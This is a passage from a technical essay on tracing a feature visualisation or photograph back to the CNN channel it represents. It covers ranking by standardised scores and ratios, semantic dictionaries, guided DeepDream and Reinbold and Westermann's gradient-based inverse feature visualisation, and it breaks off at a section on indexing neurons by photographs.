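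*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) compared four reductions: the L2 norm, the maximum, the average absolute value, and the sum of the absolute values above an automatically chosen threshold. All but the maximum worked about equally well for comparing images, and the thresholded sum gave the clearest view of individual channels. The comparison was meant to show how well a layer separates classes of image, so it doesn't settle which reduction is best for reverse search. The paper also reads the layer before its nonlinearity, where taking absolute values makes strong suppression look like a strong response. That is a mistake in reverse search, because feature visualisation raises a channel's activation, so a picture that suppresses the channel is a poor match.

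For a rendering, the natural choice is the reduction that matches the objective used to make it. This is the mean if the same motif fills the picture, and probably the central position if there is one motif in the middle. With a photograph, the searcher can crop to the part that has the wanted look, such as the wheels of a car, and then use the mean, so that a large background such as a lawn doesn't dominate the average.

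### Why the strongest channel is often the wrong one

Some channels respond to almost everything. A channel that detects a common texture, or simply brightness, can be near the top of the list for most pictures, so finding it there provides little information. Researchers who build image search engines have the same problem when they compare photographs by their channel responses. Kalantidis and colleagues reduce the influence of such channels with a weight that depends on how much of the picture activates them. If $Q_k$ is the share of positions where channel $k$ is above zero, $K$ the number of channels and $\epsilon$ a small constant, the weight is

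$$w_k = \log\frac{K\epsilon + \sum_j Q_j}{\epsilon + Q_k}$$

In a layer of 512 channels that are active at 20 percent of positions on average, a channel active at 90 percent gets a weight of about 4.7, and one active at 1 percent gets about 9.2. *Adaptive Co-weighting Deep Convolutional Features For Object Retrieval* (2018) uses a channel's average activation instead of its share of active positions, and also gives small weights to channels that respond in many regions.

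These weights work well for photographs of buildings but badly for tracing a rendering. In a picture made with the channel objective, the right channel is active nearly everywhere, so it gets one of the lowest weights. The searcher has to test a channel on other pictures to find out whether it responds to everything.

A second difficulty is that channels have different scales. Multiplying one filter's weights and bias by ten makes its responses after the ReLU ten times larger, but dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by ten keeps the network's output the same. Training therefore doesn't have to give channels comparable scales, and a response of 8 in one channel may be weaker, relative to that channel's usual responses, than a response of 2 in another.

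Even with equal scales, related channels can respond strongly to the same picture, as with the hartebeest and the impala. Reinbold and Westermann give the example of stripes that excite a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. A cross consists of bars in two directions, and stripes supply one of them. Suppose stripes excite both detectors to 10, while a full cross excites the cross detector to 20. A person would easily match the stripes to the stripe detector, but the raw responses are tied. Reinbold and Westermann argue that a picture should represent the neurons that no other picture could excite more strongly. A cross would excite the cross detector more than stripes do, so stripes represent only the stripe detector.

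Real networks have many such related neurons. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) attributes InceptionV1's many neurons for snouts, fur, eyes, ears and head orientations to the dog breeds in ImageNet. A rendering of a dog's snout will probably include some fur and so excite several of these neurons. Other relationships are less obvious. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) found that the zebra and lionfish units in the output layer of a ResNet18 respond strongly to each other's top photographs, because both animals have black and white stripes. The Siberian husky unit responded most strongly to a photograph from the "dogsled" class and also tended to respond to snowy backgrounds.

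A raw ranking provides only limited evidence. In Reinbold and Westermann's tests on block 4c of GoogLeNet, response vectors were typically about 45 degrees away from the target vectors.

### Standardised scores and ratios

Two corrections deal with most of these problems. The first compares the response with the channel's usual behaviour. The searcher runs a set of ordinary images through the network, applies the same reduction, and computes each channel's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The second correction divides the response by the channel's response to its own feature visualisation $V_k$:

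$$z_k = \frac{r_k(P) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad q_k = \frac{r_k(P)}{r_k(V_k)}$$

Multiplying a channel's filter by ten changes neither score, because the factor cancels. The table below shows how far the rankings can differ in an invented example with three channels.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the picture | **8** | 5 | 2 |
| Mean on ordinary images | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
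| Standard deviation on ordinary images | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Standardised score | 0.5 | 3 | **5** |
| Response to its own visualisation | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Ratio | 0.20 | **0.83** | 0.10 |

Ranking by raw response puts A first because A has the highest activation. That activation affects what the next layer receives but has little to do with appearance. A's response of 8 is barely above its usual 7.

Channel C ranks first by standardised score, which measures how unusual each channel's response to the picture is. The picture therefore probably contains a feature that C detects and most images lack. It may contain only a trace of this feature, since C's response of 2 is a tenth of its response to its own visualisation.

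The ratio ranks B first because B's response is closest to the one its own visualisation gets. For tracing a rendering, this is the most relevant of the three measures, because if the picture were C's visualisation, made with the same settings, C would respond with about 20 instead of 2. The ratio also separates the stripe detector from the cross detector, with 10/10 = 1 for stripes and 10/20 = 0.5 for crosses.

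A high ratio can still mislead if the channel's own visualisation is poor. B responds with only 6 to its own picture, and an average ordinary image already gives it a ratio of 2/6, or 0.33. Subtracting the ordinary mean from both parts of the ratio corrects for this:

$$q_k' = \frac{r_k(P) - \mu_k}{r_k(V_k) - \mu_k}$$

The results are 0.03 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.08 for C, so B still ranks first. Rendering settings also affect the results. Bocini's DeepDream pictures reached much higher activations than Lucid's, so dividing a response to one kind of picture by a response to the other can give a ratio well above or far below 1, even for the right channel.

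For a photograph, the standardised score is usually better. Optimised images activate a channel much more strongly than most photographs do, so the ratios will mostly be low and the differences between them hard to interpret. The ordinary images used as the baseline for the standardised score should include the kinds of things the channels detect. Bykov and colleagues show a CLIP unit that responds to *Star Wars*, a subject missing from ImageNet. With ImageNet as the baseline, that unit's mean and standard deviation would come only from images without its subject, and a single frame from the films could give it an enormous score.

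Photographs are a doubtful baseline for a rendering. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, so many channels may get extreme standardised scores on any rendering. Computing $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ from the visualisations of other channels in the same layer avoids this mismatch. A catalogue such as Devkar's already contains these pictures. If the searcher has the weights used to make the catalogue, a layer of 512 channels requires 512 extra forward passes.

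Those passes also make it possible to compare whole response vectors. Bykov and colleagues do this to measure how similar two channels are. They feed the network the pictures that excite channel $i$ most, record the average response of every channel in the layer as a vector $\mathbf{r}_i$, and do the same for channel $j$. The distance depends on the angle between the vectors:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(\mathbf{r}_i,\mathbf{r}_j)}$$

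In their ResNet18 example, which compares two output units at a time, the vectors for Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute point in nearly the same direction, while those for Siberian husky and aircraft carrier are at right angles. They made these comparisons to find unusual units, such as watermark detectors, but the same method could help with reverse search. The searcher would store the response vector of every channel's visualisation and look for the one closest in angle to that of $P$. In the stripes example, the picture gives 10 for both detectors, and so does the stripe detector's visualisation, so the angle between their vectors is zero. If the cross detector's visualisation gives 10 for stripes and 20 for crosses, its angle to the picture's vector is about 18 degrees, which breaks the tie in favour of the stripe detector. The method works only if the renderings have similar settings,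 and it cannot separate two channels whose visualisations excite the whole layer in the same way.

### Several pictures of one subject

A single photograph has a background, camera angle and lighting unrelated to the wanted look. Using several pictures of the same subject and keeping only the channels they share removes much of the influence of these details.

A programming exercise called *Deepdream and Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for the Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog. It runs Kelpie photographs through a network called VGG19, ranks the channels in each layer by the L2 norm of their maps, and counts how often each channel makes the top ten. It skips the first 20 of the 37 stages in the network's convolutional part, since these detect basic features such as edges. In each remaining stage, it selects up to five channels that made the top ten for at least four photographs. To test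 the selection, it sets these channels to zero and runs the classifier again. All but one of the Kelpie photographs lost their label, while the control pictures kept theirs.

This is decent evidence that some of the selected channels matter for recognising Kelpies. It is weaker evidence about appearance, because removing a channel can change a label even if the channel's visualisation looks nothing like a dog. The count is also high for channels that respond to everything, since they make the top ten for any photograph. To remove them, one could run the same count on pictures of other subjects and drop the channels that have high counts on both.

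*Summit* describes another flaw in using a fixed top ten. The list includes nine irrelevant channels when one channel responds strongly and the rest barely respond, and it leaves out 30 relevant ones when 40 respond about equally. *Summit* instead divides each channel's maximum by the total for the layer, then keeps channels from the highest share down until their shares add up to more than 3 percent. In a layer of 512 equally active channels, this keeps about 15. If the top channel has 5 percent of the total, this keeps only that channel.

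Before combining pictures, it is worth checking that they have enough in common. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues take the set $S_i$ of most active channels for each image and divide the number of channels that two images share by the number that appear in either set:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

Two top-ten lists with five channels in common score 5/15, or 0.33. In their example, images of Egyptian cats had few top channels in common, while tiger sharks and white sharks had many. A low score among the searcher's own pictures suggests that they have several different looks and that a list of their shared channels will be short or misleading.

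Their tool also displays channels as rows and images as columns, with the images grouped by class or however the user chooses. A searcher could put pictures with the wanted look in one group and pictures without it in another. A channel that responds to the look would then appear as a dark stripe across the first group only.

The searcher still has to look at the remaining channels' pictures. *PCACE* (2021) ranks the channels of VGG-16 statistically for one class, Egyptian cats, and then shows optimised pictures of the top five in each convolutional layer. VGG-16 has 13 such layers, so the searcher views 65 pictures instead of 4,224. At two seconds each, this takes about two minutes instead of 2 hours 21 minutes. A channel's optimised picture is the same for every class, so the same catalogue can be used for every search and only the ranking changes.

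### One position, with a picture beside each score

When the look occupies only part of a photograph, the searcher can rank the channels at that position alone. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues built an interface that does this for GoogLeNet in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). When the user moves the pointer over a photograph of a dog, the interface selects a position on the layer's grid and lists the most active channels there, each with its feature visualisation. They call this pairing of activations and pictures a semantic dictionary. Google's 2018 announcement of the same name contrasts the uninformative "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired".

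For reverse search, the channel numbers behind those pictures are just as useful. The searcher can point to the part of the photograph with the right look, view the strongest 20 channels or so, and note the number of the one whose picture matches. Errors in the ranking matter much less this way, because the searcher will still see the right channel if it is seventh on the list. Someone tracing an existing rendering can use the same method, with the rendering as input.

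Searching with a picture also helps when the target is hard to describe in words. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ slightly in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. "Floppy ear" describes all of them, but an artist may want only one. Some looks have no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

A 14 by 14 grid gives 196 ranked lists, and moving by one position can change the order, so a single position can be a narrow basis for choosing a channel. The interface scales each position by the overall strength of its activations, so a user can avoid areas where the layer detects little. Averaging over a few neighbouring positions gives a more stable list. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that a semantic dictionary depends on each neuron having a fairly consistent meaning that its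 visualisation shows accurately. A polysemantic neuron can rank high for a reason that its picture doesn't show.

A searcher can also change the picture and watch how the scores change. Sietzen and colleagues built a tool that shows how selected neurons respond to a 3D model of a dog as the user alters its lighting, texture, shape or background. When they removed the dog's texture, the dog-related neurons responded less, and a standard network labelled the smooth model a piggy bank. Someone looking for a fur texture can use such changes to separate channels that respond to fur from those that respond to a dog's outline.

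### Copying a look with a guide image

An artist may not need a channel number. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* includes a version of DeepDream that takes a second picture, called a guide, and draws its patterns into the first. The example uses a photograph of flowers as the guide for a photograph of the sky.

The program first runs the guide through the network and stores the activations at every position of a chosen layer, here the output of block 3b. Each position $q$ of the guide has a vector $\mathbf{g}_q$ with one entry for each of the layer's 480 channels. The program then computes the corresponding vector $\mathbf{a}_p(I)$ for every position $p$ of the picture it is changing, and finds the guide position whose vector has the largest dot product with it. Gradient steps increase these best matches:

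$$J(I) = \sum_p \max_q \; \mathbf{a}_p(I)\cdot\mathbf{g}_q$$

For example, if part of the sky already has a faint curve, the best match may be the edge of a petal, and the next step makes the curve more like a petal. Many channels usually contribute to this change at once, in proportions set by the guide. The program can therefore reproduce a look that no single channel has, but it does not provide an identifier for that look.

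The dot product has the same weakness as a raw ranking. It grows with the overall strength of the guide's activations, so one busy part of the flower photograph may be the best match for much of the sky, and channels that respond to everything add to every match. Cropping the guide to the wanted texture reduces the first problem. Dividing each guide vector by its length would also help, but the notebook doesn't do this.

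An artist who later wants a reusable channel number can find the guide position the program matches most often and rank the channels there by standardised score. Rendering the top few separately will show whether any of them produces the look by itself.

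## Recovering the target from the gradient

Ranking compares how strongly the channels respond to a picture. Reinbold and Westermann instead examine how those responses would change if the picture changed slightly. Feature visualisation keeps altering a picture as long as this raises the objective, so by the end hardly any small change can make the target channel respond more. Small changes can usually still increase the responses of other channels, such as the cross detector when a picture shows only stripes. The target should therefore be the channel, or combination of channels, whose response no small change can increase.

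The method, called inverse feature visualisation, returns a whole target vector, so in principle it also works for pictures optimised for several channels at once, and it gives the weight of each channel. However, the searcher has to know the objective, and the picture has to be close to an optimum of it. This rules out photographs and probably most published visualisations.

### The objective and its gradient

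Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the response vector of a layer and $\mathbf{x}$ the target vector, scaled to length 1. Reinbold and Westermann use a family of objectives from the Lucid library:

$$S_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y}\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}\right)^k$$

Here $k$ is an exponent, not a channel number. The product $\mathbf{x}^T\mathbf{y}$ multiplies each response by its weight and adds up the results, so for a single-channel target it is that channel's response. The fraction in brackets is the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$. It equals 1 when the responses have the same proportions as the target, and it falls as channels outside the target respond more strongly. Setting $k=0$ removes this cosine term.

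Suppose a layer has two channels and the target is channel 1. A picture with responses (8, 6) has a response vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.8, so with $k=2$ the objective is $8 \times 0.8^2 = 5.12$. A second picture with responses (9, 12) has length 15 and cosine 0.6, which gives $9 \times 0.6^2 = 3.24$. The first picture scores higher because the objective penalises activity in channel 2. With $k=0$ the second picture would score higher, 9 to 8.

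The next step is to find how the objective changes with the picture. A backward pass through the network gives the gradient of one channel's response, which has one number for every colour value in the picture. Stacking these gradients gives the Jacobian $\mathrm{D}\mathbf{y}$, a table with one row per channel. Writing $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{y}/\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla S_{\mathbf{x}} = (k+1)\,(\mathbf{x}^T\bar{\mathbf{y}})^k\;\mathbf{x}^T Z_k(\mathbf{y})\,\mathrm{D}\mathbf{y}, \qquad Z_k(\mathbf{y}) = \mathrm{Id} - \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar{\mathbf{y}}\bar{\mathbf{y}}^T$$

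where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $Z_k$ shrinks the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that points along the response vector to $1/(k+1)$ of its length, which is a third for $k=2$, and leaves the rest of $\mathbf{x}$ unchanged. When $k=0$ it changes nothing, and the gradient is simply a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows.

Apart from the number in front, the gradient is linear in $\mathbf{x}$, which makes the problem easy to solve. Reinbold and Westermann drop that number, because for $k>0$ it is zero for every $\mathbf{x}$ at right angles to $\mathbf{y}$. Those vectors correspond to minima or saddle points of the objective, and in a layer of 512 channels they fill 511 dimensions, so keeping the factor would produce endless false answers. The remaining problem is

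$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert=1} \big\lVert \mathbf{x}^T Z_k(\mathbf{y})\,\mathrm{D}\mathbf{y} \big\rVert^2$$

The solution is the left-singular vector of $M = Z_k(\mathbf{y})\,\mathrm{D}\mathbf{y}$ with the smallest singular value. This is the unit-length set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the rows of $M$ as short as possible. One can compute it as an eigenvector of the smaller matrix $MM^T$. For block 4c of GoogLeNet with a 224-pixel picture, $MM^T$ is 512 × 512, while $M$ is 512 × 150,528. Since $-\mathbf{x}$ is as valid a solution as $\mathbf{x}$, the searcher flips the sign if the largest entry is negative.

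The whole procedure takes one forward pass, one backward pass per channel and one matrix decomposition. Ranking needs only the forward pass.

### A case with two channels

With $k=0$ and a picture of only two pixel values, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the Jacobian is

$$\mathrm{D}\mathbf{y} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Channel 1 barely reacts to changes in the picture, as its row has length 0.1. The row for channel 2 has length 5, so a small step in the right direction would raise its response considerably. If one of the two is the target, it should be channel 1. The calculation looks for the smallest eigenvalue of

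$$MM^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is about 0.0064, with eigenvector $\mathbf{x}^* \approx (1, -0.012)$. This is within 0.7 degrees of the target vector for channel 1. The small negative entry appears because subtracting a little of row 2 cancels part of row 1, which shortens the gradient from 0.1 to 0.08. The responses themselves play no part when $k=0$, so channel 2 could respond twice as strongly as channel 1 and the answer would be the same.

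If we add a third channel with a dead filter, one that never responds to anything, its row is (0, 0), and $\mathbf{x} = (0, 0, 1)$ gives a gradient of exactly zero. This is smaller than 0.08, so the calculation returns the dead channel, as it would for any picture.

Reinbold and Westermann exclude such trivial solutions by accepting only vectors $\mathbf{x}$ for which $Z_k(\mathbf{y})\mathbf{x}$ lies in what they call the critical space $C$. This space leaves out the directions whose gradient vanishes for every picture. In the example, $C$ consists of channels 1 and 2, and the answer is again close to channel 1.

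A trivial solution need not be a single channel, so finding $C$ in a real network takes more than deleting rows of zeros. Reinbold and Westermann make pictures for random known targets, compute the Jacobian for each picture, and collect the directions with very small singular values. They then look for directions that recur across pictures. Because real gradients are never exactly zero, Reinbold and Westermann set a threshold for "very small", and they count two directions as the same if they are less than 45 degrees apart. Different thresholds can give different critical spaces, so the searcher tests each space on pictures with known targets and keeps the one that recovers those targets best.

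### The test on GoogLeNet

The main experiment used the 512 channels of block 4c. Reinbold and Westermann chose 300 target vectors, of which 150 contained a single channel and 150 were mixtures with no negative weights, ranging from nearly one channel to nearly equal amounts of all 512. They had to control this range because random directions in 512 dimensions almost never come close to a single channel.

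They made each picture with $k=2$, and reduced each activation map to one number by taking local maxima and then the mean. The optimisation took 3,000 steps with Adam and 500 with L-BFGS, a method that converges more precisely to an optimum. They used no random shifts or rotations. They then tried to recover the targets from the finished pictures, without removing any trivial solutions.

The recovered vectors were about 10 degrees from the true targets (a cosine of 0.98), with very few outliers. The response vectors of the same pictures were about 45 degrees away (a cosine of 0.7) and varied widely.

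These angles probably overstate the difference for someone who wants only one channel number. If the target is a single channel, the right channel comes first whenever the error is below 45 degrees. At 10 degrees, its entry is about 0.98, and all the other entries together have a length of 0.17. At 45 degrees, a wrong channel could tie with it only by holding the entire remaining length of 0.71. If the other 511 channels shared that length equally, each would have an entry of 0.03. A plain ranking may therefore have put the right channel first for many of the single-channel pictures. Reinbold and Westermann report angles and not ranks, so it is unclear how often the gradient corrects a wrong first choice. The improvement is more valuable for mixtures, where the searcher needs the weights as well as the names of the channels.

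They also checked whether each picture was an optimum for the recovered vector. Starting from the finished picture, they ran Adam for another 500 steps with that vector as the target. They then used SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, to compare the pictures before and after these steps. If the vector is right, the picture is already near an optimum and should hardly change.

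Almost all the pictures kept a high SSIM. When Reinbold and Westermann used the response vector as the target instead, the pictures changed noticeably more, many of them about as much as with a random vector. The changes were mostly fine-grained patterns. DeepDream relies on the same effect.

The check doesn't require the true target, so a searcher can use it on a picture of unknown origin. Searchers need such a check because the calculation returns a vector for any picture, even a holiday photograph. But SSIM stayed below 1 even with the true target. Adam adapts its step sizes as it runs, and after a restart its first steps can move a picture away from an unstable optimum and towards a different one.

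The table gives the average time in seconds per picture on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. Reinbold and Westermann processed pictures in batches, so a picture processed alone may take longer than this average.

| Layer | Channels | Making the picture | Jacobian | Solving for the target | Re-optimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, block 4c | 512 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
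| DenseNet, third block | 342 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DenseNet, output layer | 10 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| SRNet, eighth residual block | 64 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

Recovering a target in block 4c took 0.9 seconds, about a twentieth of the time it took to make the picture. Rendering all 512 channels for comparison would take nearly two and a half hours at 17.3 seconds each. If the other blocks take the same time per channel, computing the Jacobians for all 5,488 output channels of PyTorch's GoogLeNet would take about eight seconds, so speed is not an obstacle to searching the whole network. But the method provides no way to compare smallest singular values across layers, so the searcher would have to check the best answer from each layer separately.

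### DenseNet and SRNet

The method failed at first on the ten outputs of a DenseNet, a network that sorts small images into ten classes. Reinbold and Westermann tested two copies, one of which was trained without images of class 4. In both, the vector (1, 1, …, 1) was a trivial solution, because hardly any change to a picture alters the sum of the outputs. Adding the same amount to all ten outputs doesn't change the probabilities the classifier computes from them, and training favoured small weights, so the networks had probably learned not to use any weight to raise all the outputs together. In the copy trained without class 4, the output for that class was a second trivial solution, because it was dead.

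After these directions were removed, the method performed well on both networks, but the part of a target that lies in a removed direction can't be recovered. With $k=0$, removing (1, 1, …, 1) from a target for one of ten outputs leaves 0.9 for that output and −0.1 for each of the others, which is still easy to read. But if a target consists only of the dead output, removing that output's direction leaves nothing.

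The DenseNet tests also show when the SSIM check can mislead. Some pictures changed considerably during re-optimisation even though the recovered vector was accurate, because much of their target lay in the removed directions. Discarding every answer with a low SSIM would therefore lose some correct ones. For other pictures, re-optimising with the true target gave an SSIM below 0.7, which means the original optimisation had never reached a stable optimum. The method could not recover those targets accurately.

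SRNet gave the best results. Unlike the other networks, it enlarges low-resolution maps of the depth and slope of 3D surfaces. Reinbold and Westermann recovered targets for 64 of its filters to within 5 degrees every time. The method evidently doesn't depend on photographs or class labels, though 64 filters is few compared with the 512 in block 4c.

### Removing the cosine term

All the results so far, except the worked example, use objectives with $k=2$. The cosine term makes the search easier because it forces the optimisation to suppress channels outside the target, so the responses carry more information about the target. As $k$ grows without limit, the answer converges to the scaled response vector, and ranking alone would be enough.

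With $k=0$, the results depend on the number of channels:

| Layer | Channels included | Result with $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| SRNet, eighth residual block | 64 | Errors below 20 degrees |
| DenseNet, third block | 160 | Clearly better than the response vector |
| DenseNet, third block | More than 288 | Almost all errors between 70 and 90 degrees |
| GoogLeNet, block 4c | 96 to 256 | Increasingly poor |
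| GoogLeNet, block 4c | More than 256 | Most answers at right angles to the target |

In a large layer, a random vector is also nearly at right angles to the target, so most of the answers in the last row are worthless.

Extra channels make the target harder to recover because the search looks for the combination of rows with the shortest sum, and every added row offers new ways for rows to cancel. An added row can never make the shortest sum longer, because the search can give the new channel a weight of zero. The target's own gradient stays the same length, so with hundreds of channels, some meaningless combination is likely to have a shorter gradient than the real target, especially if the optimisation stopped a little early. The two-channel example shows this effect, where a trace of channel 2 shortened the gradient from 0.1 to 0.08.

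Reinbold and Westermann found that a critical space alone would not solve this problem. The true targets were spread over many singular vectors, so there was no small set of false directions to remove.

How each activation map is reduced to one number also matters. In a test on the first 80 filters of DenseNet's third block with $k=0$, taking local maxima and then the mean gave nearly perfect results, while a plain mean and the value of the central neuron both failed to give meaningful answers. With $k=2$, all three methods worked.

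### Published visualisations

The obvious use for the method is on an exact rendering from a known network, such as a picture saved from *Feature Visualization* or its appendix. But most of those pictures come from the plain channel objective, which Lucent's *Native Objectives* also lists as the default. In Reinbold and Westermann's notation, this objective is $k=0$ with a plain mean. That combination failed on a set of only 80 DenseNet filters, and every block of GoogLeNet has at least 256 output channels.

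The published pictures differ from the test pictures in other ways as well:

| | GoogLeNet test | Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* | Effect on recovering the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine exponent | 2 | 0 | Severe in large layers |
| Reduction of the map | Local maxima, then mean | Mean | Severe when the exponent is 0 |
| Random shifts, scaling and rotation | None | At every step | Untested |
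| Optimisation | 3,000 steps of Adam, 500 of L-BFGS | 2,560 steps of Adam | Probably harmful if the picture is unfinished |
| Image stored as | Pixel values | Fourier components with separated colours | None found |

With random transformations, the optimisation raises the average response over many shifted, scaled and rotated copies of the picture. When it finishes, the average gradient over those copies should be near zero, but the gradient at the untransformed picture can still be large. Reinbold and Westermann leave this case to future work.

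An unfinished picture causes similar trouble. *Feature Visualization* notes that ordinary gradient descent keeps improving a picture as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the picture is still changing, but very slowly. This describes a simpler optimiser than the one used for the published pictures, but it shows that a picture can look finished long before its gradient vanishes.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. Reinbold and Westermann repeated the GoogLeNet and DenseNet tests with pictures stored as Fourier components. This made the pictures look notably different, but they recovered the targets equally well. Poor image quality did not hurt recovery, as long as the optimisation used no random transformations. Unfortunately, people rarely publish the noisy pictures that suit the method.

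These differences suggest that the published method would usually fail on the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, though Reinbold and Westermann did not test any of them. It would be more likely to work on a picture made with a cosine term. The documentation of a TensorFlow library, also titled *Feature Visualization*, lists an objective for directions whose cosine exponent is 2 by default, the value that worked in the tests. Someone who wants others to be able to trace new pictures could use such an objective and leave out the random transformations, but the pictures would be noisier, and writing the identifier in the file name is much easier.

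Saving a picture can also introduce small errors that affect the gradient, because image files round every colour value to one of 256 levels and many formats compress the picture further. Pixels near black or white cause a separate problem, because Reinbold and Westermann keep colours within range by optimising unlimited numbers and passing them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 for a mid-grey value and about 0.01 for a value of 0.99, so nearly white pixels contribute little to any channel's gradient. A value of exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite input to the sigmoid, so the searcher has to move such values slightly inside the range before starting.

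Reinbold and Westermann wanted to use the method to compare networks. They would visualise a channel in one network, invert the picture in another, and so find two channels that represent the same thing. This would also help someone with a picture from an unavailable network find the closest channel in an available one. They acknowledge that it doesn't work yet. A picture that is optimal for one network may be far from any optimum for another, and the size of the gradient doesn't show how far away the nearest optimum is.

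### Later work

Few people seem to have taken up the method since 2020. Reinbold's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Measures for Processing and Exploring Large-Scale Data Domains* (2022), gives it a chapter and presents it as a first step towards automating the comparison of visualisations, which researchers had done by hand. Reinbold's university page, *M.Sc. Christian Reinbold*, lists the paper only as a preprint. It also lists two bachelor's theses on the gaps the paper left open, one about inverting feature visualisation with image priors and the other about the method's robustness.

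Newer research with similar names addresses different problems. *FeatInv* (2025) takes the activations of a whole layer and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce natural-looking pictures that reproduce them. Its "inversion" goes from features to a picture, so it doesn't identify a channel.

Feature visualisation has also moved away from the objectives that Reinbold and Westermann studied. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) introduce VITAL, which produces pictures by matching distributions of features. The gradient of such an objective is probably not linear in a target vector, and the singular vector calculation requires that linearity. A searcher would need a new derivation for each objective of this kind.

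### Comparing single channels

Most searchers want one channel and have no use for a list of 512 weights. They can therefore avoid the main cause of failure at $k=0$, the meaningless combinations, by testing only single channels. If the target vector has one entry of 1 at channel $i$, then $\mathbf{x}^T\mathrm{D}\mathbf{y}$ is simply row $i$ of the Jacobian. The candidate is the channel whose response has the shortest gradient:

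$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert \nabla y_i(P) \rVert$$

For the two-channel example, this compares 0.1 with 5 and picks channel 1. It needs no matrix decomposition, and the searcher can run backward passes only for a shortlist from a ranking. For objectives with a cosine term, the gradient to compare is $\nabla y_i - \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar{y}_i\,\nabla\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert$, which comes from the same formula for $Z_k$. This requires the rows for the whole layer, because $\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert$ depends on every channel.

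Raw gradient lengths have the same scaling problem as raw responses. A channel with small weights has short gradients for every picture, and a dead channel has none at all. Dividing by the response removes the effect of scale, and dividing again by the channel's usual value corrects for channels that react little to any change. With $V_j$ as the visualisation of another channel in the layer, the score is

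$$h_i(P) = \frac{\lVert\nabla y_i(P)\rVert}{y_i(P)}, \qquad s_i = \frac{h_i(P)}{\operatorname{median}_{j\neq i}\, h_i(V_j)}$$

These formulas assume that responses are read after the ReLU, so none is negative. The searcher leaves out any channel that does not respond to $P$, because the target of a successful visualisation must be active. The next table shows the score for four invented channels, with the channel that would be picked under each measure in bold.

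| | Target | Related channel | Channel with small weights | Channel that responds to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 20 | **24** | 0.3 | 15 |
| Gradient length | 0.4 | 6 | **0.06** | 0.15 |
| Gradient divided by response | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.2 | **0.01** |
| Usual value of that quotient | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Score | **0.04** | 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 |

The related channel responds most, but small changes to the picture would still raise its response considerably. The channel that responds to everything has a very short gradient for its response, but that is normal for it. Only the target's gradient is unusually short.

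Computing the usual values for a 512-channel layer from 50 reference pictures takes 25,600 backward passes, or about 35 seconds at the speed Reinbold and Westermann measured. The searcher can reuse the results for every picture made with similar settings.

If the picture comes from an optimisation with random transformations, the searcher can apply $m$ transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$ of the same kind and average the gradients before measuring their length:

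$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \nabla_P\, y_i\big(T_t(P)\big)$$

For the right channel, the gradients of the transformed copies should largely cancel out. Averaging over 20 transformations takes about 14 seconds for block 4c. The reference values need the same averaging, which raises their computing time to about 12 minutes per layer.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this shortcut, with or without the averaging. It removes the false combinations but still assumes that the target's gradient is unusually short, which may not hold for an unfinished or heavily compressed picture. One could test it by rendering 150 single channels of block 4c with the published settings, saving them as ordinary image files, and counting how often the lowest score and the highest response each identify the right channel. At 17.3 seconds per picture, the rendering would take about 43 minutes.

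## Searching with words or a reference image

Ranking and gradient methods both start from a picture, so they can't help someone who has only a phrase such as "overlapping blue feathers". A second model that embeds both pictures and text makes it possible to search with a phrase. The searcher computes one embedding for each neuron, stores it with the neuron's identifier, and can then compare any query with the whole collection in a fraction of a second.

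The second model is usually CLIP, whose image encoder and text encoder were trained together on captioned pictures. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowered the picture's similarity to the other $N-1$ captions. A photograph of feathers therefore has an embedding close to that of the word "feathers". In some of the catalogues and examples above, CLIP is the network under study. Here it is used only for comparison, so the neurons can belong to almost any vision network.

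Because a neuron is not itself a picture or text, a search has to represent it with photographs, words or feature visualisations. That choice largely determines which visual appearances the search can find.

### Indexing neurons by their photographs

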